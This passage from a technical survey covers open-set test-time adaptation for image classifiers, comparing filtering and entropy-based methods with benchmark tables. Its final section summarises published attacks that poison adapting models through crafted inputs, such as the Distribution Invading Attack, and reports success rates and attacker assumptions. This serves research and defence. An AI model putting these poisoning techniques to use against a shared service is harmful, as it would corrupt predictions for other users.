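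Step 2 always finds two groups, so the system rejects wanted images when the stream is clean. If four known-class images score 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.65, the tightest split falls between 0.85 and 0.70, and the system rejects half of them. AdaND therefore adds an image of random noise after every eight inputs and labels it "unwanted". If the noise image scores 0.10, the best split falls between 0.65 and 0.10, and all four known-class images pass. On a clean stream of ImageNet photographs, the detector without added noise accepted and correctly labelled only 37.5% of the images, compared with 47.7% for frozen CLIP. With added noise, it reached 64.0%.

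On contaminated streams, averaged over four kinds of unwanted image, the results were:

| Known classes | Frozen CLIP: known correct / unwanted rejected (%) | AdaND: known correct / unwanted rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.6 / 91.1 | 89.3 / 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.5 / 84.7 | 63.9 / 82.0 |
| ImageNet | 53.4 / 82.4 | 62.2 / 88.7 |

Rejected known-class images count as errors here too. The classifier never changes, so AdaND doesn't make CLIP better at recognizing foggy images, and the whole gain in the first figure comes from mistakenly rejecting fewer known-class images. On CIFAR-10-C at the mildest severity, with house numbers in the stream, *SoTTA* classified slightly more known-class images correctly than AdaND (83.7% against 82.2%), but it rejected only 85.0% of the house numbers, compared with 99.9% for AdaND.

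The detector can also decide which images *Tent* may use to update the classifier. On CIFAR-10, this combination raised accuracy on known-class images from 89.3% to 93.6% but lowered the share of unwanted images rejected from 97.8% to 94.3%. *Tent* with a confidence filter rejected only 70.2%.

The added noise makes the detector worse at rejecting unwanted images that resemble known ones. Random pixels look so unlike any photograph that they can lower the threshold enough for the detector to accept unknown objects similar to the known ones. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, the average rejection rate was 90.4% without the noise and 82.0% with it. AdaND rejected 44.2% of one collection of scenes, compared with 64.5% for frozen CLIP. On ImageNet mixed with NINCO, a set of hand-checked images from outside ImageNet's classes, the detector rejected 78.0% of the unwanted images without added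 noise and 55.7% with it.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the labels have to come from the frozen model. The detector did better on most datasets when it learned from its own decisions. But on ImageNet, when half the images in the stream were unwanted, the harmonic mean of the two accuracies fell from 73.1% to 41.3%. They attribute the drop to accumulating errors, the same feedback that ruins self-scoring filters. Labels from the frozen model prevent this feedback, but they are useful only where CLIP can already tell most known images from unwanted ones.

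### Memory and extra passes

| Method | What the system stores in addition | Extra work for each input |
|---|---|---|
| OSTTA | Source model | One forward pass |
| Primary-Auxiliary Filtering with combined prediction | Source model and slow average | Two forward passes |
| MoTTA | Pruned copy and a memory of selected images | One forward pass through a smaller network, plus extra gradient steps in each update |
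| AdaND | One linear layer and a short queue of features | One noise image for every eight inputs |

A second model that only makes predictions adds little memory use, because most of the memory in adaptation goes to intermediate results stored for computing gradients. Lee and colleagues found that adding OSTTA to *Tent* raised memory use on small images only from 556 to 565 megabytes, but increased the time per batch by half, from 18 to 27 milliseconds. For street scenes, memory use rose by 12% and time by 29%. CoTTA, which averages predictions over many altered copies of each image, needed 36 gigabytes and 379 milliseconds in the small-image test.

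Lee, Lee and Lee measured 24 milliseconds per batch for *Tent*, 56 for OSTTA, 83 for their own method, 784 for RoTTA and 925 for CoTTA. Their method's two extra forward passes thus more than tripled *Tent*'s running time, but the method was still far faster than those that rely on many altered copies.

AdaND has the smallest overhead relative to its base model because it computes no gradients through CLIP. In batches of 128, it used 4.57 gigabytes of memory, compared with 4.54 for frozen CLIP and 14.99 for *Tent*. It took about 13% longer than frozen CLIP and less than half as long as *Tent*.

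## Separating unknown objects and updating on them differently

A filter can keep a flamingo out of the updates, but then the model learns nothing from it and may label the next flamingo just as confidently. The system can instead sort each batch into images that probably belong to a known class and images that probably don't, then make the model more confident about the first group and less confident about the second. Researchers had already trained classifiers before deployment to be unsure about outliers, using outlier images they had collected. Gao and colleagues brought the idea to test-time adaptation in 2024 with UniEnt, and Primary-Auxiliary Filtering later used the same opposing updates.

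### How UniEnt sorts a batch

UniEnt uses the source model to measure how closely each image resembles the known classes:

1. The source model converts each image into a feature vector $g(x)$, the list of numbers from which its last layer computes the class scores.
2. The last layer has a weight vector $w_c$ for each class. UniEnt treats this as the class's prototype, meaning the typical direction of its features, and finds the prototype closest in direction to the image:
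$$s(x) = \max_c \frac{g(x) \cdot w_c}{\|g(x)\|\,\|w_c\|}.$$
3. The system rescales these similarities to lie between 0 and 1.
4. It fits two bell curves to them (a two-component Gaussian mixture). The fitting procedure alternates between estimating which curve each score came from and adjusting the curves to match. The curve with the higher mean represents the known classes.
5. If $N_k$ and $N_u$ are the known and unknown curves and $q$ is the estimated share of known-class images, the probability that an image belongs to a known class is
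$$\pi(x) = \frac{q\,N_k(s)}{q\,N_k(s) + (1-q)\,N_u(s)}.$$
Images with a probability of at least 0.5 go into the likely known group.

Suppose the known curve is centred on 0.7 and the unknown curve on 0.4, both have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two groups are equally large. A pedestrian in fog with a similarity of 0.6 then has an 82% probability of belonging to a known class, and a flamingo with a similarity of 0.5 has an 18% probability.

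UniEnt sets the threshold between known and unknown images from the data, so the threshold can move when fog lowers every similarity. Bad updates can't corrupt the similarities, because they come from the source model, which never changes. But the source model is also less reliable in fog, so UniEnt can misclassify many known-class images as unknown, as Lee, Lee and Lee found.

### The opposing updates

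UniEnt then changes the adapting model's parameters to reduce

$$L = \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}\, H(x)}_{\text{likely known}} \;-\; \lambda_1 \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}\, H(x)}_{\text{likely unknown}} \;-\; \lambda_2 H(\bar p).$$

Because of the minus sign before $\lambda_1$, the update raises the entropy of predictions on images that likely show unknown objects, which spreads the predicted probability over more classes. In the last term, $\bar p$ is the average prediction over the whole batch. Raising its entropy discourages the model from putting every image into the same class.

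UniEnt+ doesn't assign each image to one group. It weights the two opposing terms by the probabilities from step 5:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \big[\pi(x) - \lambda_1\,(1-\pi(x))\big]\,H(x) \;-\; \lambda_2 H(\bar p).$$

With $\lambda_1 = 0.2$, a setting Gao and colleagues tested, the pedestrian's entropy gets a weight of 0.78 and the flamingo's gets 0.02. The weight is negative only when the probability that an object belongs to a known class is below one in six. UniEnt+ therefore barely changes the model's confidence about this borderline flamingo, whereas UniEnt would reduce it.

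Both versions work as additions to existing methods. The table shows results on CIFAR-10-C with an equal number of corrupted house numbers.

| Method | Known-class accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tent* | 79.4 | 65.4 | 95.9 |
| *Tent*, discarding likely unknown images | 85.0 | 81.8 | 68.9 |
| *Tent* with UniEnt | 84.3 | 92.3 | 36.7 |
| *Tent* with UniEnt+ | 84.0 | 93.2 | 32.7 |
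| EATA | 80.9 | 84.3 | 71.7 |
| EATA with UniEnt+ | 85.2 | 97.0 | 14.3 |

The second and third rows compare discarding likely unknown images with making the model less confident about them. Reducing confidence raised AUROC by 10.5 points but lowered accuracy by 0.7 points compared with discarding. The main benefit is therefore better recognition of unknown objects, and anyone who needs only accurate labels for known ones would do slightly better to discard.

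Over ten rounds without a reset, *Tent*'s accuracy fell to 32.6%, but with UniEnt it stayed at 84.1%. AUROC with UniEnt fell from 92.3% to 88.5%.

But the results depend on the settings. When Gao and colleagues added UniEnt to OSTTA on CIFAR-100-C, raising $\lambda_2$ from 0.1 to 1 lowered accuracy from 58.7% to 43.9%. Batches also need to be fairly large. With *Tent* as the base method, OSCR was 55.2% for batches of 64 but 31.5% for batches of eight, below the source model's 39.9%.

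The gains were much smaller on ImageNet-C. Adding UniEnt to *Tent* raised AUROC from 51.3% to 56.3%, still not far above chance. With a vision transformer in place of a ResNet-50, UniEnt raised AUROC from 59.5% to 67.1% but lowered accuracy from 62.9% to 58.8%. Li and Shelhamer later compared UniEnt with other filters in their common test.

### How often the sorting is wrong

Opposing updates require a reliable way to tell the two groups apart. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* that none exists. They measured how often several rules put an image into the right group, including some based on entropy and others based on the energy score, $\log \sum_c e^{s_c}$, which is high when the raw class scores $s_c$ are large.

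| Images sorted correctly (%) | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Tiny-ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 74.7 | 70.7 | 59.2 | 55.4 |
| Entropy, split into two clusters | 70.2 | 67.7 | 56.8 | 58.3 |
| Energy, split into two clusters | 73.9 | 65.9 | 56.8 | 55.0 |
| Entropy, best possible threshold | 76.0 | 70.2 | 59.9 | 67.1 |
| Energy, best possible threshold | 75.4 | 68.8 | 60.5 | 65.4 |

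For the last two rows, Zhao and colleagues tried every threshold and kept the one that scored best against the true labels, which no deployed system could do. Even then, entropy put about a quarter of the images into the wrong group on CIFAR-10-C and a third on ImageNet-C. Guessing would put half in the wrong group if half the images were unknown, as in their main tests.

A sorting error does more harm here than in a filter. A filter that wrongly rejects a pedestrian in fog loses one useful example, but if UniEnt puts the pedestrian in the unknown group, the update pushes the model away from the right answer. In the earlier two-class example, ten updates raised the probability of "pedestrian" from 0.60 to 0.90. With the sign reversed and the same step size, they would lower it to about 0.51. The reversed push is strongest when the model is about 82% confident, so it can most harm predictions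 on images that the model recognises fairly well. A flamingo wrongly placed in the known group makes the model more confident about flamingos, as in *Tent*.

UniEnt still reached an AUROC above 92% on CIFAR-10-C, partly because correctly sorted images outnumber the others by about three to one. All the images update the same parameters, so the errors partly cancel out. The table also probably describes models that had not yet benefited from the opposing updates. If the scores of the two groups followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 92% would allow a threshold that sorts about 84% of images correctly. On ImageNet-C, the mixture sorted only 55% correctly, so there were nearly as many wrong updates as right ones. This may be why UniEnt helped so little there.

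### Changing the length and direction of feature vectors

Zhao and colleagues propose ROSETTA, which keeps the sorting but replaces entropy maximisation. Their argument starts from the formula for a class score. Leaving out a constant, the score of class $c$ for an image with feature vector $a$ is

$$s_c = \|w_c\|\,\|a\|\cos\theta_c,$$

where $\theta_c$ is the angle between the features and the class's weight vector. The weights $w_c$ stay fixed during adaptation. The model can therefore become more confident either by turning the feature vector towards the right class or by making it longer.

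Entropy minimisation made the feature vectors longer in tests on CIFAR-10-C mixed with corrupted house numbers. Their average length (the feature norm) rose steadily as *Tent*-style updates went through the corruptions, even though the updates used only images judged likely to show known objects. Without adaptation, it stayed stable.

Longer feature vectors increase confidence for all images, including those of unknown objects. Suppose all weight vectors have length 1 and all feature vectors have length 5. A pedestrian in fog has cosines of 0.5 with "pedestrian" and 0.3 with "road sign", so the scores differ by 1 and the confidence is 73%. A flamingo has cosines of 0.35 and 0.25, and a confidence of 62%. If all feature vectors double in length, the confidences rise to 88% and 73%. The flamingo's confidence now matches the pedestrian's original confidence, so a threshold chosen earlier would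 accept it. Rotating the pedestrian's feature vector until its cosine with "pedestrian" is 0.6 would instead raise the pedestrian's confidence to 82% without requiring any change in the flamingo's.

They also observe that unknown images should have shorter feature vectors than known ones. Earlier research had found this pattern in ordinary classifiers, where a short vector tends to go with low confidence.

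ROSETTA adds one loss for each observation:

$$L_{\text{ang}} = \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}\big(1 - \cos(a, \mu_c)\big)}_{\text{likely known}}, \qquad L_{\text{norm}} = \underbrace{\operatorname{mean} \textstyle\sum_j |a_j|}_{\text{likely unknown}}.$$

The angular loss turns the features of likely known images towards the prototype $\mu_c$ of their predicted class. This prototype starts as the class's weight vector and, with each batch, moves 0.5% of the way towards the average features of the images newly assigned to that class. The norm loss shortens the feature vectors of likely unknown images. ROSETTA combines both losses with entropy minimisation on the likely known group and the term that discourages collapse into one class.

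Zhao and colleagues found an exception to their premise, in which known-class images had shorter vectors than unknown ones at the start of adaptation. On Tiny-ImageNet-C with Gaussian noise, the first corruption in the stream, detecting unknown objects by vector length gave an AUROC of 48%, slightly worse than guessing. They have no explanation for this. In such cases, the norm loss has to reverse the difference in length before it can help.

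### What ROSETTA adds

The ablation with *Tent* shows the effect of each loss:

| Losses | CIFAR-10-C: accuracy / AUROC (%) | CIFAR-100-C: accuracy / AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *Tent* | 79.4 / 65.4 | 54.7 / 65.0 |
| Entropy minimisation on likely known images | 85.0 / 81.8 | 59.3 / 86.1 |
| The same, with the angular loss | 85.7 / 85.6 | 60.9 / 86.0 |
| The same, with both new losses | 84.3 / 93.8 | 59.2 / 91.8 |

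The angular loss improved accuracy on both datasets. The norm loss greatly improved the detection of unknown objects but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 1.7 points, so ROSETTA still has the trade-off between classification and detection that it was meant to remove. On CIFAR-10-C, ROSETTA's AUROC is 93.75% and UniEnt's is 92.28%, while their accuracies are almost identical.

On ImageNet-C, *Tent* with ROSETTA reached an AUROC of 57.35%, one point above UniEnt. Its FPR95 was still 95%, so nearly all unknown images would have passed. With OSTTA as the base method on CIFAR-10-C, UniEnt+ had a higher AUROC than ROSETTA, 97.4% against 96.1%.

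In a test closer to real use, Zhao and colleagues adapted a street-scene model to photographs taken at night or in bad weather. ROSETTA raised the average overlap between predicted and true regions over *Tent* by 0.07 points in fog, 0.01 at night, 0.24 in rain and 0.25 in snow. These differences are too small to matter much in practice, though UniEnt did no better than *Tent* in any of the four conditions.

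ROSETTA still depends on the imperfect sorting. If a pedestrian is sorted into the unknown group, the norm loss shortens its feature vector and lowers the model's confidence. If a flamingo is put in the known group, the angular loss pulls it towards a class it doesn't belong to.

### Prototypes that follow the stream

UniEnt's prototypes come from the source model and never change. An earlier method, from *On the Robustness of Open-World Test-Time Training* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023), also created prototypes for unknown objects as they appeared. If an image was far from every existing prototype, its features became a new "unknown" prototype. A queue held the latest 100. The model then learned to move similar images away from the known classes, so one flamingo could help it recognise later flamingos.

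Li and colleagues tested models on CIFAR-10-C, with house numbers as the unknown images, and scored them by the harmonic mean of accuracy on known classes and the share of unknown images rejected. The unadapted model with a detector scored 71.5%. Training with prototypes for both known and unknown objects raised the score to 77.4%, and adding a loss that keeps the overall distribution of accepted features close to that of the training data raised it to 86.4%. With that loss but no prototype training, the model scored 82.8%, so the loss accounted for more of the gain than the prototypes did.

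UAPA, which *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* proposes, keeps the opposing entropy updates but changes how the system sorts images. It adds a measure of uncertainty to the prototype similarity. For $C$ classes with raw scores $s_c$, the uncertainty is

$$U = \frac{C}{\sum_c \big(1 + \log(1 + e^{s_c})\big)}.$$

Large scores count as evidence for the known classes and lower $U$. $U$ therefore reflects the overall size of the scores, which the class probabilities leave out. Scores of 5, 4 and 3 give the same probabilities as scores of 2, 1 and 0, but $U$ is 0.20 for the first set and 0.42 for the second. However, $U$ is not a calibrated probability of error, because it changes if every score rises by the same amount.

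The system rescales $U$ within each batch to a value $\tilde U$ between 0 and 1, and combines it with the largest cosine similarity to a class prototype:

$$S = \lambda\,(1 - \max_c \cos\theta_c) + (1-\lambda)\,\tilde U.$$

An image counts as known if $S$ is below a fixed threshold. For a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet-C, $\lambda$ is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.65. With these values, the uncertainty affects the decision only when the cosine is between 0.28 and 0.39. Images above that range always count as known, and images below it never do.

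UAPA also maintains a second set of prototypes, which it updates as images arrive. It groups the features of accepted images by predicted class, and after every ten batches that contain accepted images, it moves each prototype a tenth of the way towards the average of the features collected for its class. An extra loss pulls likely known images towards the prototype of their predicted class and pushes likely unknown images away from the nearest prototype.

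With *Tent* as the base method, UAPA reached 84.5% accuracy and 96.2% AUROC on CIFAR-10-C with house numbers. UniEnt scored 84.3% and 92.2% in the same tests. ROSETTA's AUROC was only 85.1%, although Zhao and colleagues had reported 93.8%. The lower figure is close to their result without the norm loss, so the loss may have had little effect in the rerun. UAPA's lead over UniEnt is better supported than its lead over ROSETTA, because UniEnt's scores in the rerun nearly match the original ones.

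The new sorting rule accounts for only a small part of that lead. Replacing it with UniEnt's Gaussian mixture and keeping the rest of UAPA lowered average OSCR on the two CIFAR benchmarks from 70.2% to 69.4%. UniEnt itself scored 68.1%.

House numbers are also easy to distinguish from animals and vehicles. In a harder test, 80% of the CIFAR classes were known and 20% were unknown. UAPA's AUROC was 64.3%, compared with 62.2% for UniEnt. On Tiny-ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50, UAPA's was 67.5% and UniEnt's was 61.8%.

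### When a known object gets the wrong label

A system can correctly sort a pedestrian in fog into the known classes and still label it a road sign. *Beyond Domain Alignment* (Bian, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in DOCO, the method that Yang and colleagues introduced in *Back to Source*.

DOCO keeps a vision transformer's weights fixed and adapts a "prompt", eight extra vectors fed into the network with the image. It splits each batch into two clusters, likely known and likely unknown images, by distance from the class prototypes. It then adjusts the prompt so that the features of the likely known images have nearly the same mean and standard deviation as those of the training data, while the similarities between images change as little as possible. DOCO applies the new prompt to the likely unknown images too but, unlike UniEnt, does not learn from them. It assumes that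 fog changes the features of pedestrians and flamingos in the same way, so once the prompt compensates for the fog, a flamingo should again look different from the known classes.

On ImageNet-C with six collections of unknown objects, DOCO reached an average accuracy of 61.5% and an AUROC of 82.7%. UniEnt, which Yang and colleagues combined with EATA, reached 57.8% and 77.0%. Sorting the images helped only when DOCO also applied the new prompt to the likely unknown ones. DOCO's average harmonic mean of accuracy and AUROC was 70.1%. It fell to 67.6% when DOCO learned the prompt from the whole batch, and to 65.9% when it sorted the images but didn't apply the prompt to the likely unknown ones.

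Bian and colleagues show with a counterexample that DOCO's objective can be fully satisfied while every label is wrong. If the features of four classes point north, south, east and west, a corruption that reverses every feature doesn't change their mean, their spread or the angles between images. Each feature still lies exactly on a class prototype, so a filter based on prototype distance would accept every image, even though each now has the label of the opposite class.

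The problem also occurs with real corruptions, though they are less extreme. In one test, DOCO's objective improved at all 27 points where Bian and colleagues checked it, yet the correct class weakened relative to a competing class in 52% of the comparisons. In another test, which used a stabilised version of DOCO, the model mislabelled 25% of the known-class images that the system had correctly sorted as known.

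Their remedy, ClassReST, is a small network that corrects the features of image patches after the transformer's third block. They train it before deployment on pairs of clean and artificially corrupted training images with known labels. Suppose the score of "pedestrian" is 3 points above that of "road sign" for a clean picture but only 0.5 points above it for the foggy version. The network learns a correction that brings the lead back towards 3. It is also trained with the usual objective of predicting the right class, which provides most of the benefit. In one test, the usual objective raised accuracy from 56.2% to 60.4%, and adding the objective of matching the clean scores raised it to 61.4%.

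The correcting network stays frozen during deployment, and its output does not affect the updates. Flamingo images therefore can't damage the network, but those that the system sorts as known can still distort DOCO's prompt. ClassReST also dampens prompt changes that go against the direction of recent ones.

Bian and colleagues tested the system on streams that mixed four corruptions in every batch. Across six collections of unknown objects, average accuracy was 61.0%, compared with 54.1% for DOCO, and AUROC was 78.1%, compared with 73.0%. With the adapted model kept the same, switching on the correcting network added 5.5 points of accuracy and 2.2 points of AUROC. The network corrected the labels of 2,274 known-class images and made 745 correct ones wrong. On the usual sequence of 15 corruptions, the harmonic mean of accuracy and AUROC was 72.6%, compared with DOCO's published 70.1%.

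Part of this advantage comes from extra information. ClassReST needs labelled training images and a way to simulate corruptions before deployment, while DOCO needs only a few hundred unlabelled training images and UniEnt needs none.

### How many unknown objects each method expects

The Gaussian mixture in UniEnt and the two clusters in DOCO always divide the images into two groups, even if the stream contains no unknown objects. AdaND's designers solved a similar problem by adding noise images. In UniEnt, the least typical pedestrians end up in the unknown group, and the update makes the model less certain about them. Zhao and colleagues measured the resulting loss on streams that contained only known classes:

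| Accuracy (%) | *Tent* | UniEnt | UniEnt+ | ROSETTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 85.9 | 83.3 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 33.1 | 36.6 | 36.0 | 36.6 |
| ImageNet-C | 45.9 | 44.5 | 40.0 | 47.0 |

UniEnt+ did worst on ImageNet-C, scoring 6 points below *Tent*, while ROSETTA scored one point above it. DOCO should suffer less from this problem, because a pedestrian in the wrong cluster is only left out of the prompt's training data. In a separate ImageNet-C test without unknown objects, Yang and colleagues measured accuracies of 60.6% for DOCO, 59.1% for UniEnt and 58.1% for *Tent*.

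When streams contained unknown objects, UniEnt coped well with different proportions of them. On CIFAR-100-C, its OSCR stayed between 56% and 58% as Gao and colleagues varied the number of unknown images from 0.2 to 1 per known-class image. ROSETTA was slightly better than UniEnt+ when there were equal numbers of known and unknown images, but slightly worse at a ratio of 0.2.

The proportion affects Li and colleagues' method for some kinds of unknown object, although they describe the method as insensitive to it. With house numbers, the result was the same at both ends of the range. With CIFAR-100 images, which look more like the known classes, the harmonic mean fell from 79.0% with equal numbers of known and unknown objects to 69.2% at a proportion of 0.2.

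UAPA's fixed threshold doesn't force a split, so all images can pass if they are similar enough to the prototypes, but the threshold has to suit the network and the dataset. On CIFAR-10-C, UAPA had a higher OSCR than its competitors at every share of unknown images from 10% to 90%, leading by 1.4 points at 10%, 3.3 points at 70% and 0.6 points at 90%.

Yang and colleagues tested DOCO with 10% to 50% unknown images, and Bian and colleagues used equal numbers of known and unknown images throughout. None of these experiments covers the range between zero and 10%, where most road cameras would probably operate.

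## Inputs crafted to spoil other users' predictions

Unwanted images may be rare in ordinary use, such as a flamingo in front of a road camera, but an attacker can choose how many to send and what they contain. Suppose a company's image-labelling service uses a single model that adapts to all its customers' photographs. One customer can then send altered images that make the model mislabel another customer's photographs.

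### How this differs from better-known attacks

If $x$ is an image of class $y$ and $\delta$ is a small alteration, an ordinary adversarial example and an attack on adaptation differ as follows:

$$\text{adversarial example: } f_\theta(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \text{attack on adaptation: } f_{\theta'}(x) \neq y.$$

Here $\theta$ is the model before the attack, and $\theta'$ is the model after it has adapted to a stream containing the attacker's images. A frozen model can make a wrong prediction on an adversarial example, but it is immune to the second kind of attack.

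Training-data poisoning also changes the model, but the attacker must get altered examples into the training set before deployment. Attacking adaptation is easier because it only requires submitting images to the running system, but each image has less influence. Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, point out that training can go over a poisoned example many times and adjust every weight. Adaptation usually uses an image once and adjusts only some of the parameters, and later benign images may undo the harm.

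Ordinary adversarial examples and techniques for poisoning training data transfer poorly to models that adapt during deployment. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) put ordinary adversarial examples into the stream and measured the errors on other people's images. Averaged over seven adaptation methods on CIFAR-10-C, the error rose only from 18.3% to 18.7%. Two techniques for poisoning training data raised it to 19.2% and 21.7%. On ImageNet-C, however, ordinary adversarial examples raised CoTTA's error from 63.0% to 68.8%, more than any attack designed for adaptation did.

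### The Distribution Invading Attack

Wu and colleagues published the Distribution Invading Attack in 2023. The attacker faces a two-level problem. At the inner level, the model adapts to the batch it receives. At the outer level, the attacker chooses malicious images for that batch so that the adapted model mislabels another user's photograph. It doesn't matter how the model labels the malicious images.

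Wu and colleagues considered three aims: giving one chosen photograph a particular wrong label, doing so while leaving the other images' labels mostly correct, and raising the error on all benign images in the batch. For the first aim, they tested six adaptation methods with batches of 200 images at medium corruption. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the six.

| Malicious share of the batch | CIFAR-10-C (%) | CIFAR-100-C (%) | ImageNet-C (%) |
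|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | not tested | not tested | 58–81 |
| 5% | 23–26 | 26–47 | 93–99 |
| 10% | 46–55 | 72–94 | 100 |
| 20% | 83–93 | over 99 | not tested |

With ten malicious images, every method gave the attacker's chosen wrong label in over 92% of trials on ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-10-C, ten images succeeded only about a quarter of the time.

In most of these tests, the attack exploited only the batch statistics, and the gradient updates of methods such as *Tent* did little to weaken it. Wu and colleagues suspect that networks with more batch-normalisation layers are easier to attack. With 40 malicious images on CIFAR-10-C, the attack on *Tent* succeeded 83.9% of the time on a network with 28 such layers and 65.3% on one with 16. But the highest success rate, 89.6%, was on a network with 25, so the number of layers can't fully explain the differences.

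With 20% of the batch malicious, the broader attack raised *Tent*'s error on benign images from 10.5% to 27.0% on CIFAR-10-C. On ImageNet-C, with 10% malicious, it raised the error from 45.5% to 75.0%. The third aim was also achievable on CIFAR-10-C, where 40 malicious images changed the label of the chosen photograph more than 75% of the time and lowered accuracy on the other benign images by only about two points.

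These results depend on an attacker who knows the model's weights just before the batch arrives and can see all the other images in it. Wu and colleagues give the example of a malicious insider and acknowledge that outsiders might find this information hard to get. In the main tests, the malicious images also didn't have to look like ordinary photographs.

### The dispute over realism

In *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025) object to a further assumption, that the attacker knows the correct labels of the other users' images, since even an insider would see only the model's predictions. The objection applies to the attack on all benign images and to the version that protects bystanders, but not to the simplest targeted attack, for which the attacker needs only the wrong label they want the model to give.

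When Rifat and colleagues removed the labels, the broad attack lost most of its effect, and existing adaptation methods looked fairly safe. They then designed an attack that needs no labels, and it did about as much damage as the original did with labels, and sometimes more. Their attacker still has an insider's access to the model's current weights, which is also unrealistic.

Cong and colleagues had assumed much less access. Their attacker sees neither the target's weights nor its outputs, so it prepares images using a separate model and relies on them having a similar effect on the target. Ten such images reduced one model's accuracy from 76.2% to 41.8%, but when such images made up a tenth of the stream, the loss was only 6.1 points. The attacker must still know which adaptation method is in use and have data that resembles the training set.

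Su and colleagues set out what a realistic test should require:

- The attacker may know the architecture and the initial weights, since many systems start from a public model, but not the weights after adaptation has begun.
- The attacker can't see other users' images.
- The attack takes place while the system is serving other users. The attacker can't send everything before they arrive.
- Every image that the attacker submits counts towards a budget, including any that serve only to probe the model.

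They adapted the Distribution Invading Attack to these rules and compared it with two attacks of their own. One uses inputs on which the model's predictions are uncertain, and the other uses inputs that the model labels confidently but wrongly. The table shows the error on benign CIFAR-10-C images at the highest corruption severity. ROID is a method that keeps blending the adapted weights with the original ones.

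| Error (%) | No attack | Adapted 2023 attack | Uncertain-looking inputs | Confidently wrong inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tent* | 19.7 | 26.0 | 73.9 | 54.1 |
| EATA | 18.0 | 18.9 | 29.7 | 45.2 |
| SAR | 18.9 | 19.5 | 24.6 | 26.8 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 17.7 | 17.5 | 18.1 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 17.8 | 17.0 | 19.1 |
| Average of seven methods | 18.3 | 20.1 | 36.3 | 35.6 |

A frozen model, which never adapts, has an error of 43.8%, and every method still did far better than that under the 2023 attack. Su and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overstated the danger. But under the same rules, their own attacks made Tent much worse than the frozen model. The choice of adaptation method mattered more than the choice of attack, as the errors of CoTTA and ROID changed by less than three percentage points.

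The attacker's ignorance only partly explains why the 2023 attack performed poorly. Su and colleagues describe placing the malicious batches between the benign ones, but the original attack worked mainly by distorting the statistics of a batch that attacker and victim shared. Separating their images therefore probably weakens the attack considerably, whatever the attacker knows. Tests under these rules would then understate the danger for a service that mixes customers' images in one batch.

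In other ways the test favours the attacker, who supplies half of all the images and may alter each pixel by up to 30% of the full brightness range. Smaller shares did less damage:

| Error (%) | Attacker supplies 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tent*, uncertain-looking inputs | 39.2 | 62.2 | 73.9 |
| *Tent*, confidently wrong inputs | 22.4 | 27.6 | 54.1 |
| EATA, uncertain-looking inputs | 19.6 | 20.1 | 29.7 |
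| EATA, confidently wrong inputs | 22.2 | 28.3 | 45.2 |

When 10% of the inputs were crafted, only *Tent*'s error rose sharply, nearly doubling from its usual 20.7%, and only when the crafted inputs looked uncertain. EATA's error rose by at most about four points.

CoTTA and ROID were also less steady under other conditions. When the malicious images arrived close together instead of at regular intervals, the worst attack raised CoTTA's error from 16.2% to 20.9% and ROID's from 15.8% to 20.1%. On ImageNet-C, evenly spaced attacks raised both methods' error by about six points. Every attacked method on ImageNet-C, including Tent, still had a lower error than the frozen model's 82.1%.

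The attacker in these experiments also receives the model's full class probabilities for each submitted image, which many services don't provide. Inputs that the model misclassifies with high confidence raised EATA's error on CIFAR-10-C to 45.2% when the attacker had this feedback, and to 23.3% without it.

### Why a confidence filter misses some crafted inputs

EATA filters images by entropy and *Tent* accepts everything, so comparing them under the two attacks by Su and colleagues tests this kind of filter. Uncertain-looking inputs did more damage than confident ones to *Tent* (73.9% against 54.1%) but less to EATA (29.7% against 45.2%). EATA's filter stopped most of the damage from uncertain inputs and much less of the damage from confident ones.

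Entropy ignores which class each probability belongs to. Suppose a ten-class model is 95% sure that a picture of a dog shows a dog and spreads the remaining 5% evenly over the other classes. The entropy is 0.31, the same as if the model were 95% sure that an altered picture of a dog shows a cat. EATA's threshold for ten classes is 0.92, so both pictures pass, and both count about 1.8 times as much as a picture just below the threshold. If the model spread its probability evenly over the nine wrong classes, the entropy would be 2.20 and the filter would reject the picture.

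No threshold can separate the two dogs, because they have the same score. This matters less on ordinary streams, since confident predictions are more often right, but an attacker can send images that the model labels confidently and wrongly.

According to Su and colleagues, *Tent* is more vulnerable to uncertain inputs because such inputs produce larger gradients. This fits the earlier two-class example, in which a moderately confident prediction changed the model more than a nearly certain one.

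EATA also limits how far important parameters can move, so its results don't show the effect of the filter alone. Su and colleagues separately tested plain entropy minimisation with only an entropy threshold added, set at an eighth of EATA's. The threshold reduced the error under uncertain-looking inputs from 73.9% to 35.9%, but under confidently wrong inputs only from 54.1% to 46.2%, which is still worse than not adapting.

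SAR is an exception to this pattern. Although it also has an entropy threshold, uncertain-looking inputs raised its error on CIFAR-100-C from 31.6% to 56.1%, while confidently wrong ones raised it only to 43.3%. A threshold therefore doesn't always protect against uncertain inputs either.

### Attacks that need less access

Hoang, Vo and Do (2024), in *R.I.P*, tested an attack that uses only unaltered photographs from one class, chosen because the model mislabels them. As the model keeps adapting to its own mistakes, it becomes more confident in them and can eventually stop predicting that class. The attacker sees the returned labels but not the model's weights, its probabilities or other users' images. A customer who kept submitting pictures that the model mislabels could cause the same problem by accident.

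Hoang and colleagues measured the error averaged over all classes during 500 adaptation steps, on images with impulse noise:

| Error (%) | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, attack | CIFAR-100-C, no attack | CIFAR-100-C, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
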